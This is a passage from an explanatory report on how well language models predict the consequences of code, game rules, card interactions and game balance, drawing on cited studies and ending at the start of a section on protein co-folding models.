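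Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested 576 configurations of this method. They varied the model, the benchmark, the training data, the prompts, the part of the hidden states they read, and how they calculated the direction. No configuration was best throughout. With one version of the method, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71% to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%. The only choice that helped consistently was calculating the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong programs from that of right ones.

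Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, also found that the best layer and token differed between models. Their probe learns which layer and token to use for each model. This makes the detector more practical, but the variation is further evidence that correctness has no fixed place in the hidden states.

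Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues suspected that irrelevant differences between right and wrong programs were obscuring the signal, so they made wrong programs by introducing a single fault into right ones, such as changing a plus to a minus. A direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench. But when used to choose among the benchmark's usual four candidates, it was right 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. A direction fitted to ordinary pairs was right 56.7% of the time. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, with 47.6% for the direction fitted to single-fault pairs and 52.8% for the one fitted to ordinary pairs.

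Distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is evidently a different task from judging independent attempts. The single-fault pairs also removed any difference in authorship, so part of the drop may come from losing that clue. Either way, the results are evidence against a single direction that represents correctness in general, though hidden states could still represent correctness in a more complicated way.

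### Information the model can use

Even a reliable probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by altering the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

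One feature used to predict wrong programs is only weak evidence that the model recognises its errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong programs it flags with the share of its flags that are right, was 0.821. But the paper's percentages suggest that around 70% of the programs were wrong, in which case flagging every program would also have scored about 0.82. The feature's AUC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

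For the intervention, Tahimic and Cheng used a different feature, which was active more often before correct programs. Strengthening it fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones. Preventing the model from writing this feature into its hidden states broke 83.6% of the right programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The model clearly depends on the feature, but perhaps for writing any code at all rather than for judging correctness, because without it the model often produced only comments or nothing.

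Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that controls a model's verdict. They trained a method to find six directions, then copied the values along them from one program's hidden state into another's. In some layers of gpt-oss, this produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But on programs in a new language, a probe on those six values predicted whether the model's verdict was right only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58. In Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the corresponding values did better, with an average AUC of 0.73 on new languages, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the full hidden state.

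## Game rules written by language models and tested in play

The rules of a game can be written as a program, so much of what holds for code also holds for games. But players choose the moves, and their choices determine which rules are used. A set of rules can therefore work in thousands of carelessly played games and still fail when somebody plays well.

### Early text games

In *BYTESIZED32*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the Python code of one text game and a specification for a new one. Each game was about an everyday task, such as washing dishes in a dishwasher, and took several hundred lines of code. GPT-4 wrote 96 games for tasks it had no example of. 28% of them ran without errors when a program tried sequences of up to about three commands. This rose to 57% after GPT-4 had up to three chances to correct its code using the error messages.

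Nearly all the games contained the specified objects and actions, but a human tester could win only 38% of them, and only 51% respected ordinary physics. A game failed the physics check if, for example, it let the player take food out of a closed fridge. GPT-4 also played the games and often failed to win ones that the human tester could, so it was a poor judge of whether its own games were winnable.

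In *ByteSized32Refactored*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4o. With the original example games, 80% of the model's games ran after two rounds of corrections, but only 34% were winnable. With shorter, reorganised examples, fewer games ran (55%) but more were winnable (54%).

A language model can also replace the game's code by reading the current state and the player's command and predicting the next state. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 in this role on 31 text games. When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of a command, such as a tap turning on (up to 77.1%), than changes that the environment then makes by itself, such as a cup filling with water (up to 49.7%). Four of the researchers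 tried the task on five games that were especially hard for GPT-4 and averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

Errors also build up. At 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about 0.6%. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, reports that models trained specifically for this job now reach about 99% single-step accuracy on structured text environments. That would give a 90% chance of ten correct steps in a row, but only a 37% chance of a hundred. *From Word to World* (2025) therefore trains and tests models on staying consistent over many steps, not only on predicting the next one.

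### Playing games that a model invented

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could play games invented by a language model. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and turned each one into a Python program. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its own value to the player's score, while any other number also gives points to the opponent.

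For each game, the researchers trained agents by having them play against themselves. They also removed unsuitable games in four steps:

1. They dropped games with so many possible moves that training an agent would be impractical.
2. They dropped programs that crashed, including when players made only moves that the program itself listed as valid.
3. They had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, play the games, and dropped those that ran past 100 moves or 1.5 hours or that often caused errors. Many games never ended because o1 had implemented moves or winning conditions incorrectly.
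4. They compared agents from different stages of training, and dropped games in which no agent beat another more than 80% of the time.

Of the 1,000 games o1 wrote, 126 remained after filtering. When GPT-4o wrote the games instead, 10 remained, and eight of those were close to tic-tac-toe. Faulty rules were a common problem, but the 87% of o1's games that were removed were not necessarily all broken, because a good game of luck would also fail the last step. Combat games fell from 31.1% of the collection to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues think this is because the winning conditions of combat games are harder to describe and implement.

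None of the four steps checks whether a program matches its rulebook. The researchers checked ten of the surviving games by hand and found all ten correct, although one used a fixed list of primes that could run out. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because if a quarter of the 126 programs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance of containing no faulty ones.

Language models then played 30 rounds of each game against one of the trained agents. Four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 10% of their rounds. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31% to 36%. For each game, the researchers had a stronger agent that beat the same opponent, 91% of the time on average, so the games could be won. All the language models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how well current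 models would play.

The highest score was 36%, by o1, which had invented the games. This doesn't show that o1 misunderstood its own rules, since people also often lose at games they invent. The researchers found that only a small share of GPT-4o's failures were invalid moves, and most were ordinary defeats. In the game Cross Over, o1 traded pieces evenly but left one piece on its starting square throughout, and its opponent advanced past the undefended side. o1 could follow the rules on each move without foreseeing their consequences.

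Models can now build much larger games. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. An Anthropic engineer reported that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of a browser-based shooting game from one prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. The paper also distinguishes between inventing a good mechanic, programming it without errors and finding out what players think of it. A working first version is mainly evidence that the model can do the programming.

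### Simulators written as code

A model that predicts a game's states one by one can make a new mistake at every step. If it writes the rules as a program instead, a correct rule stays correct however long the game lasts. A simulator of this kind is called a code world model, and *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) presented it as a general framework for planning. (Meta's CWM, despite its name, is a language model trained on execution traces.) For a board game, the program needs functions like these:

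| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `initial_state` | the starting position |
| `legal_actions` | the moves allowed in a position |
| `apply_action` | the position after a move |
| `is_terminal` | whether the game is over |
| `returns` | each player's result |

A separate search algorithm chooses moves by using the simulator to look ahead, so the language model doesn't have to. The usual algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position, tries a move more often if it has turned out well so far, and then picks the move it has tried most. If the simulator is accurate, more computing time generally improves play.

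In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators for ten games, four of which they had invented so that no model could have seen them. For each game, Gemini received the rules in English and records of five playthroughs. An automatic check compared the simulator's output with every recorded move, and Gemini revised the code until it matched or had used up 500 attempts. A planner using these simulators matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games.

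However, many of those wins came from forfeits, which occur when a player fails to give a legal move in time. These are some of the results, with games going first and second combined:

| Game | New transitions simulated correctly | Wins against Gemini | Share of those wins by forfeit | Wins / losses against a planner with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 48.5% / 51.5% |
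| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 91% | 0% | 62.5% / 37.5% |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 33.5% / 30% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 100% | 100% | 7.5% / 92.5% |

The Connect Four and tic-tac-toe results are good evidence that planning with a simulator beats choosing moves directly, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The backgammon and chess wins mostly show that Gemini had trouble producing legal moves.

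The last column is a better test of the simulators because both sides plan in a similar way and differ mainly in whose rules they use. The paper describes the two planners as similarly good, which fits the first three games but not backgammon. In backgammon, the simulator got 99.93% of new transitions right, but the planner that used it lost 92.5% of its games. Rare errors in important positions could explain this, or some other difference between the two programs could.

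Card games were harder. In gin rummy, which has intricate scoring, the simulator used in the matches got less than 80% of new transitions right. The planner using it forfeited 94% of its games against a planner that had the true rules. It beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. In Hand of War, one of the invented games, the simulator got 98% of transitions right, but the planner lost about 60% of its games to an opponent that moved at random. Players in these games can't see all the cards, so the simulator also needs a function that infers the hidden ones, and this function can be wrong even when the rules are right.

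### A simulator that passed its test and lost

These results suggest that a simulator can be almost perfectly accurate and still be bad to plan with. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, set out to show this under controlled conditions. He took one of the games that Lehrach and colleagues had invented, a kind of chess on a 5-by-5 board that a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. He then added a tiebreak. If both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more pieces wins. In outline, the function that decides the result should be:

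```python
def result(state):
    if state.general_captured:
        return state.captured_by
    if state.moves == 100:
        return player_with_more_pieces(state)   # or a draw if level
    return None                                 # the game continues
```

A simulator without the tiebreak returns a draw at move 100 no matter how many pieces each player has left. The error affects a tiny share of the code and of the positions in a game, but it can mislead a planner. Under the true rules, a player who is one piece behind at move 90 must win a piece back or lose. A planner using this simulator predicts a draw, so it does not favor risky moves that might win the piece back.

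The tiebreak rarely matters in games between random players. Only 5.2% of these games reached move 100, and the tiebreak decided only 2.5% of all random games, because the players often had equal numbers of pieces. Good players protect their generals, so their games last longer. Aguilar Martín estimates that the tiebreak decides about half of the games between competent planners. That figure may be too high, since only 27.5% of such games reached move 100 in a separate measurement.

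In one experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote simulators from game rules that left out the tiebreak. Some passed an acceptance test that required them to match the true game on every move of a sample of random games. These simulators were also at least 98% accurate on the positions that their own planner visited, because the missing rule affected less than 1% of the positions.

To measure how much the missing tiebreak rule hurts play, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written version of the game that differs from the true game only in lacking that rule. He treats this version as equivalent in play to the model's simulators, based on how closely their outputs agree. Counting a draw as half a win, a planner with this version scored 0.404 against a planner with the true rules, compared with 0.495 when both planners had the true rules. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091, with a 95% interval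 of 0.065 to 0.117, based on 4,800 games in 20 batches with each batch treated as one observation.

The simulators that GPT-5.4-mini wrote did even worse:

| Simulator | Passed the test | Score against the true rules | Play cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, no tiebreak | (not applicable) | 0.404 | 0.091 |
| Model-written, tiebreak left out of the rules | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 |
| Model-written, complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 |

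Other small faults in the model's code probably contribute to the larger drop in the second row. They would also explain why even the simulators written from complete rules scored slightly below par. The tiebreak never decided a game in the samples used to test the nine simulators that passed, so those samples could not expose the fault. Whenever the tiebreak did decide a game, the simulator gave the wrong answer and the test caught it.

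Nobody had told the model the rule, so it did not misunderstand a rule it wrote. The failure shows that a simulator's agreement with a game on 100% of sampled moves, or on 98% of relevant positions, is weak evidence that planning with the simulator will go well.

### How many random games are enough?

The chance of missing a rule is easy to work out. Let r be the rule's rarity, meaning the probability that one random game triggers it in a way that exposes the error. The probability that one game doesn't is 1 − r. If the games are independent, the probability that none of N games does is (1 − r) multiplied by itself N times. A simulator without the rule passes only in that case, and then it costs its user the full play cost. The expected harm from testing such a simulator on N random games, and using it if it passes, is therefore

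harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, this gives:

| Random games in the test | Chance that the simulator passes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

(Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounded play cost of 0.12, so its values are about a third higher.)

Testing on more games lowers the chance of accepting a faulty simulator, but it doesn't make an accepted one any less faulty. A faulty simulator that passes a test of 100 games still causes a loss of 0.091. The number of games needed also grows quickly as rules get rarer. A 95% chance of catching a rule that comes up in 2.5% of random games requires about 120 games, and a rule that comes up in 0.1% requires about 3,000.

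The first factor in the formula has to be measured, but Aguilar Martín proves a limit on it. The loss in play from a faulty simulator can't exceed the probability that, at some point in a game, the planner consults the simulator about a position the simulator gets wrong. Until that happens, the planner makes the same moves as it would with the true rules. A fault that a good planner never encounters therefore doesn't affect its play, even if the fault comes up often in random play.

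The formula is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, because someone who doesn't know that a rule is missing can't know how rare it is. It also applies only to rules that are rare in random play but important in good play, and these may be uncommon. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules for Connect Four, and every one with a strong effect on good play also decided at least 12% of random games, so even a small test would catch it. On several small games with complete rules, he found no simulator that passed the test and then made errors on the positions its planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he compared a model-written simulator with the true game on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

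### Why more examples didn't help

Aguilar Martín tried several ways of showing models games that involve the missing tiebreak rule, in case random games showed it too rarely, but none worked. He gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini 54 real moves whose outcome depended on the tiebreak, and let them revise their code up to 12 times. Both programs reached 95.9% agreement on the test but still lacked the tiebreak. With 120 artificial examples, the larger model's agreement fell to 0.4% because it broke parts of the program that had been correct. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the model implemented it correctly on the first attempt.

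Each of those trials was a single run, but a larger experiment had similar results. In 120 runs with new random games at every revision, no simulator gained the tiebreak rule, although ties must have come up repeatedly in many of the runs. Aguilar Martín then discovered that his software had been cutting the error messages short, so the models seldom saw the correct result. He fixed this and ran 12 more. All 12 simulators still lacked the rule, and in nine of them the model had repaired everything else.

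He concludes that models translate rules into code but don't infer rules from examples. The results could also mean that the models trusted the written rules, which left out the tiebreak, over the examples that contradicted them. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatches but concluded that its draw at move 100 already matched the specification. A human programmer hired to implement a rulebook might do the same. Telling the models that the rules might be incomplete would help distinguish the two explanations.

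When the rules were withheld, the models failed to reproduce even the basic chess game from 40 random games. That doesn't settle the question, because the task requires inferring every rule at once. The main experiments also cover only the GPT-5.4 family, with a few runs on two other models, and Aguilar Martín accepts that stronger models might infer the missing rule.

### Beacon

In games with hidden information, a simulator with perfect rules can still fail because it draws the wrong conclusions from what a player has seen. Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon to show how severe this failure can be. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1, and they take turns playing 0 or 1. A player of type 0 must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while a player of type 1 must start with 1 and alternate in the same way. Any other move loses immediately. If both players survive eight turns each,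 they guess each other's type. If only one guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

This is trivial for a competent player, because the opponent's first move reveals the type. Two competent players always survive, guess correctly and draw. A random player survives each turn with probability 1/2, so a random game reaches the final guess with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

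Aguilar Martín wrote a simulator by hand that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it reverses the inference. In a test on 2,000 random games, all 8,156 of its inferences matched the true game. By the formula, the chance of such a result was 97%. A planner that used this simulator lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner that used a correct simulator.

He built Beacon to make the failure as extreme as possible, so it shows only that the failure can happen. Ordinary games may be much less prone to it. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, 8,000 random games covered every situation that competent players reached in his sample. Players get deep into a round of betting by raising, and good players raise less than random ones, so random play gets at least as deep.

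A test can also miss a fault because it never runs the function that contains it. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín invented a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, and asked GPT-5.4 to write a simulator without telling it which square was hidden. The simulator matched the true game on every move, but was right about what the players could see only 2% of the time. No number of games would have revealed this, because the test compared only moves and results.

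### Testing on competent play

The formula suggests choosing test games in which the rule comes up more often. Suppose a quarter of games between good players would expose a missing tiebreak. The probability that ten games between good players would all fail to expose it is then 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, compared with 78% for ten random games.

When Aguilar Martín replaced just one of the 2,000 random Beacon games with a game between competent planners, the test found four wrong inferences and rejected the simulator. A systematic search that followed each line of play to its end also found the fault, after examining only 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In the chess variant, adding competently played games lowered agreement on the test from 100% to 99.96%. That is enough to reject a simulator if the test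 requires perfect agreement, but not if it accepts anything above 99.9%.

A planner that uses a faulty simulator may avoid the positions that would reveal the simulator's errors, so Aguilar Martín used the true rules to generate the competently played games for the test. He could do this because he already had a correct program for every game. Someone who asks a model to implement a new rulebook usually has no such program, and would need records of skilled people playing under a referee who knows the rules.

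The study is one author's work on small games, and he chose the tiebreak because it was likely to cause this failure, so the results don't show how often simulators fail this way in practice. The backgammon losses might be an example that wasn't set up in advance, but Lehrach and colleagues didn't trace them to particular errors. Stronger players may also reach positions that the planner in the test never did, so a test based on last year's best play could miss a rule that matters in this year's.

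## Game cards and levels: predicting how pieces interact

Designers often add a single piece, such as a card or a level, to a game that already works. These pieces are short and follow strict conventions, so a model can easily learn to write authentic-looking ones. But a piece's value depends on everything it interacts with in play, and its own text describes almost none of those things. The trading-card game Magic: The Gathering has well over 10,000 different cards, so one new card creates as many new pairs and far more combinations of three.

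Card combinations affect who wins. In *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"*, Rigaux and Kashima (2026) trained a network to predict how well real players' decks would do. The network represents each card in the context of the others, and it consistently beat linear models, which essentially add up each card's separate contribution.

### Early generators

In 2015, a Twitter account called RoboRosewater began posting one computer-generated Magic card a day. Boing Boing (2015) reported that the cards came from a recurrent neural network, an older type that processes text one symbol at a time. The network imitated the text of existing cards, and people had to work out whether the results were playable.

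The game designer Andy Wallace assessed about 830 of the cards because he wanted to hold a tournament with them. In *Urza's Dream Engine & The RoboRosewater RoboDraft* (2017), he reported that about 40% were legal, 5% were legal but did nothing, 5% needed a small correction and 50% didn't work under the rules. One pointless card required players to pay the cost of the spells they cast, which they have to do anyway. Wallace ignored how strong the cards were, yet he found the tournament very playable, with several workable strategies. That is weak evidence of good design, because players look for the best strategy in whatever cards they get.

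A program can do some of the checking for levels. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. Todd, Earle and colleagues (2023), in *Level Generation Through Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 438,000 levels and used a search program to try to solve the levels it generated. 54% were well formed and solvable. When they trained it on only 0.1% of the levels, the share rose to 80%, but almost none of the levels were new because the model was copying. A high share of playable levels is therefore poor evidence of understanding unless the levels are also original.

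Todd and colleagues also distinguish two properties that a designer might ask for, the number of empty squares in a level and the length of its solution. Anyone can count the squares, but finding the solution's length usually requires solving the level, since a level that looks simple can need a long solution.

MarioGPT, a model that writes Super Mario Bros. levels, makes a limited prediction about play. Its training levels had a player's path marked on them, so it draws a path through each level it generates. In *MarioGPT*, Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues (2023) tested 250 levels with a program that plays the game, which completed 88.4% of them. In those levels, the drawn path differed in height from the program's path by 1.15 tiles on average. In the levels the program couldn't complete, the difference was 4.56 tiles, which suggests that the model had drawn some impossible routes.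 Some paths also stayed in the air too long, but the model may have learned this from the training paths, which came from a solver less bound by the game's physics.

### Testing pairs of cards

Slay the Spire is a single-player game in which the player fights enemies with a deck of cards and adds cards to it along the way. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs*, used it to test whether language models can predict how cards interact from their text alone. They paired each of 75 cards with every card in the set, including itself, in both orders, which gives 5,625 pairs.

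For each pair of cards, the models had to say whether playing card A and later card B has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. A pair has positive synergy if the difference helps the player and negative synergy if it hurts. The prompt explained the rules and gave eight worked examples. It left out the cards' names so that models would rely less on what they had learned about particular cards, though a model might still recognise a card from its description.

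Two basic cards show why order matters. Strike deals 6 damage. Bash deals 8 and makes the enemy Vulnerable, which means it takes 50% more damage from later attacks. *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers* (2024) also uses these cards as examples.

| Order | Damage | Sum of separate effects | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, then Strike | 8 + (6 × 1.5) = 17 | 14 | positive |
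| Strike, then Bash | 6 + 8 = 14 | 14 | none |

Negative synergies are often harder to see. Blood for Blood is an attack that takes less energy to play each time the player loses health. Barricade lets the player keep Block, which protects against damage, from one turn to the next. Both cards are useful, and neither one's description mentions the other's effect. But a player who has used Barricade will probably build up Block over several turns and lose health less often, so Blood for Blood will still take a lot of energy to play.

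### What 81% accuracy means

GPT-4o, the best model in the study, labelled 81% of the pairs correctly. However, 4,553 of the 5,625 pairs have no synergy, so always answering "no synergy" would also score 81%. Bateni and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the F1 score, which they calculate separately for each label:

precision = share of the pairs given a label that really have it

recall = share of the pairs that really have a label that are given it

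F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o found about 39 of the 125 pairs with negative synergy (recall 0.31) and wrongly labelled around 300 others as negative (precision 0.11), which gives an F1 of 0.16. The last column below is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so the rare negative pairs count as much as the common neutral ones.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, positive | F1, none | F1, negative | Average F1 |
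|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no synergy" | 81% | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 79% | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76% | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's average of 0.56 is well above the 0.30 from always giving the same answer, so it used some information from the descriptions. Only 2.2% of pairs are negative, so even its negative labels were right about five times as often as random labels would be. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 160 examples, chosen partly to include negative synergies, raised its accuracy but didn't help with the negative pairs.

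Some of the labels are judgement calls. Wild Strike deals damage but puts a useless card called a Wound into the player's draw pile. Battle Trance then draws three cards. The pair could be labelled negative, because the Wound might be one of the three, or positive, because drawing more cards makes a single Wound less of a burden. There are only 125 negative pairs, so a few dozen disputed labels could change the F1 for that class considerably. The scores for positive pairs are more reliable because there are 947 of them.

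### Where GPT-4o went wrong

Bateni and colleagues read GPT-4o's explanations and sorted its mistakes into types. One type, timing errors, involves the order of events or how soon an effect matters. In one pair of cards, the first makes the player lose 1 health and draw an extra card every turn, and the second deals 7 damage for each card in the player's hand. GPT-4o noted that a larger hand would increase the damage on later turns, but answered "no synergy" because nothing would change on the first turn. Later turns counted according to the prompt, so GPT-4o had predicted the interaction correctly but misapplied the definition of synergy.

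In a game-state error, the model assumes an unusually good or bad situation and attributes the effects of that situation to the two cards. Rule errors are closer to a failure to predict what the cards do. For example, GPT-4o evaluated playing one card and then using a second to copy a card in the player's hand. It picked the first card to copy, although the prompt stated that a card leaves the hand when the player uses it. Models make similar mistakes when tracing programs, where they interpret a line correctly but get the current state wrong.

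### Reasoning models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from a different task, predicting whether a whole game is fair before anyone plays it. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 121 two-player board games, most of them newly invented variants of tic-tac-toe. They could estimate the result of perfect play, scored as −1, 0 or 1, for 78 of the games, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.5 of that estimate.

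GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, compared with 69% for people who had never played the games, 88% for GPT-5, and 91% for a program that simulated many games. So GPT-5 predicted the consequences of a small set of rules almost as well as simulation did. Collins and colleagues could not see GPT-5's reasoning, but they could read the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an open model. It simulated play for some games but more often used analogies or calculation. These games have far fewer interacting parts than a card game, so the results may not apply to large sets of cards.

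Current models have also become much better at playing card games. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (2026) that frontier models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra lost all 11 games of the sequel it played at the hardest setting, though it reached the final bosses in five. The two results are compatible, because a player that wins 20% of its games would lose 11 in a row about 9% of the time. Epoch AI also let its models consult the game's wiki, while Chen and Xie did not.

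Winning these games depends on choosing cards that work together, so the best current models can evidently use many interactions between cards. But these wins don't directly test whether a model can predict how a new card will interact with others before it exists in the game, as a designer must, because a player sees the result of every move and can adjust.

### Checking balance with a formula

*Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had language models fight battles between teams of three Pokémon and design new attacks. An attack has a power, an accuracy (its chance of hitting) and a limit on how often the player can use it. The researchers judged whether an attack was balanced using a fixed formula that requires powerful attacks to be less accurate and to have fewer uses. The prompt told the models about these trade-offs.

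The models that won more battles weren't consistently better at designing attacks. Claude won 8 of its 40 tournament battles, but 80% of the attacks it designed one at a time passed as balanced. Grok won 28 of 40, but 50% of its attacks passed. When the models designed four attacks at once, Grok did better, with 77.5% to Claude's 70.8%. Each model designed just 30 single attacks, so part of this reversal could be chance.

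The formula is a poor measure of balance in any case, because it doesn't test the attacks in a battle. Suppose one attack has a power of 60 and always hits, while another has a power of 120 and hits 70% of the time. The second is stronger on average (120 × 0.7 = 84), but the first is better against an opponent weak enough for either attack to finish, because it never misses. How often the weaker attack is enough depends on the other Pokémon and their attacks, which the formula ignores. Satisfying the formula is therefore more like getting the number of empty squares right in a Sokoban level than predicting the length of its solution.

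### Measuring balance through play

Designers can avoid relying on such predictions by having models play the game many times and adjusting the rules to fit the results. *RuleSmith* (2026) does this for a small strategy game in which two unequal sides, Empire and Nomads, fight on a 7-by-7 board. The system can change 12 numbers in the rules, such as the cost of a soldier or the damage of an attack, which allows about 19 billion combinations. For each combination it tries, two language models play 16 to 64 games, and it calculates

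imbalance = |Empire's win rate − 0.5| + |Nomads' win rate − 0.5| + 0.5 × draw rate

An optimisation algorithm then uses the results so far to choose the next combination. With the default rules, Empire won 11.3% of 300 games. After about 3,500 games of tuning, it won 47.6% of 500 new games (95% interval 43.3% to 52.0%). The two language models only had to play well enough for the effect of a rule change to show up in the results, and did not have to predict that effect.

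However, the tuned rules are balanced only for particular players. In one experiment, the researchers tuned the rules with an 8-billion-parameter model as Empire and a weaker 2-billion-parameter model as Nomads, and Empire won 52% of the games. When the stronger model played both sides under the same rules, Empire won only 29%. The optimiser had made up for the weaker player by giving Nomads an advantage.

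Weak test players may also miss problems that skilled people would find. Three people played 120 games against RuleSmith's models and won 103. When they played each other, Empire won 53.3% of 60 games, which is reassuring, but with so few games the true rate could plausibly be between about 41% and 65%. An even win rate could also hide a dull strategy that works equally well for both sides. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, looked closely at a version of Slay the Spire that a model had written. Most of the faults it found take time to appear or an experienced player to notice.

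Language models can provide useful information about a game's difficulty even when they play it poorly. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with Slay the Spire and the word game Wordle, models' performance tracked the difficulty people reported, even though the models played worse than the average person.

Chen and Xie's work on Slay the Spire 2 suggests that the value of a deck, too, depends on who plays it. They compared a small network they had trained through play with Spire Mentor, a program that searches through possible moves during fights. Each system makes two kinds of decisions: how to fight, and everything else, including which cards to add and which route to take. Chen and Xie combined one system's fighting with the other's remaining decisions and had each combination play the same 400 games with one of the game's characters:

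| Cards and route chosen by | Wins when Spire Mentor fights | Wins when the network fights |
|---|---|---|
| Spire Mentor | 67 | 22 |
| The network | 52 | 41 |

Spire Mentor and the network each won more often with their own choices. With another character, both did better with the network's choices. So the better deck sometimes depends on who will play it, and a card's description doesn't contain that information.

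## Protein structures: altered chemistry and laboratory results

Designers can find out how a new game card behaves by having people or programs play with it. But protein simulations are approximate, so someone usually has to make a designed protein and measure what it does.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The amino acids in the chain, known as residues, all have the same few backbone atoms but differ in their side chains. Some side chains carry an electric charge, while others are oily and repel water.

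Co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. The user supplies the protein's sequence of amino acids and the chemical formula of, say, a drug, and the model returns a position for every atom. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the design these models share. A large network computes how each pair of parts in the complex relates, using the protein's sequence and an alignment of similar sequences from nature. A smaller network then generates the positions by diffusion, starting from random positions and refining them step by step. Different runs can give different structures, so users typically generate several and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

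Each structure is a still picture. It doesn't show how the protein moves, how tightly the drug binds or whether it binds at all.

A molecule binds to a protein if it fits into place without its atoms overlapping the protein's and if the attraction between them is strong enough. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen atoms on one side can form weak bonds with oxygen or nitrogen atoms on the other, and oily surfaces stick together in water. Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *BoltzGen*, explain the usual measure of strength, the dissociation constant:

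Kd = rate at which the two molecules come apart / rate at which they come together

A lower Kd means tighter binding. A drug with a Kd of 10 nanomolar occupies half of its targets at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. Antibody drugs often have a Kd in the low nanomolar range or below.

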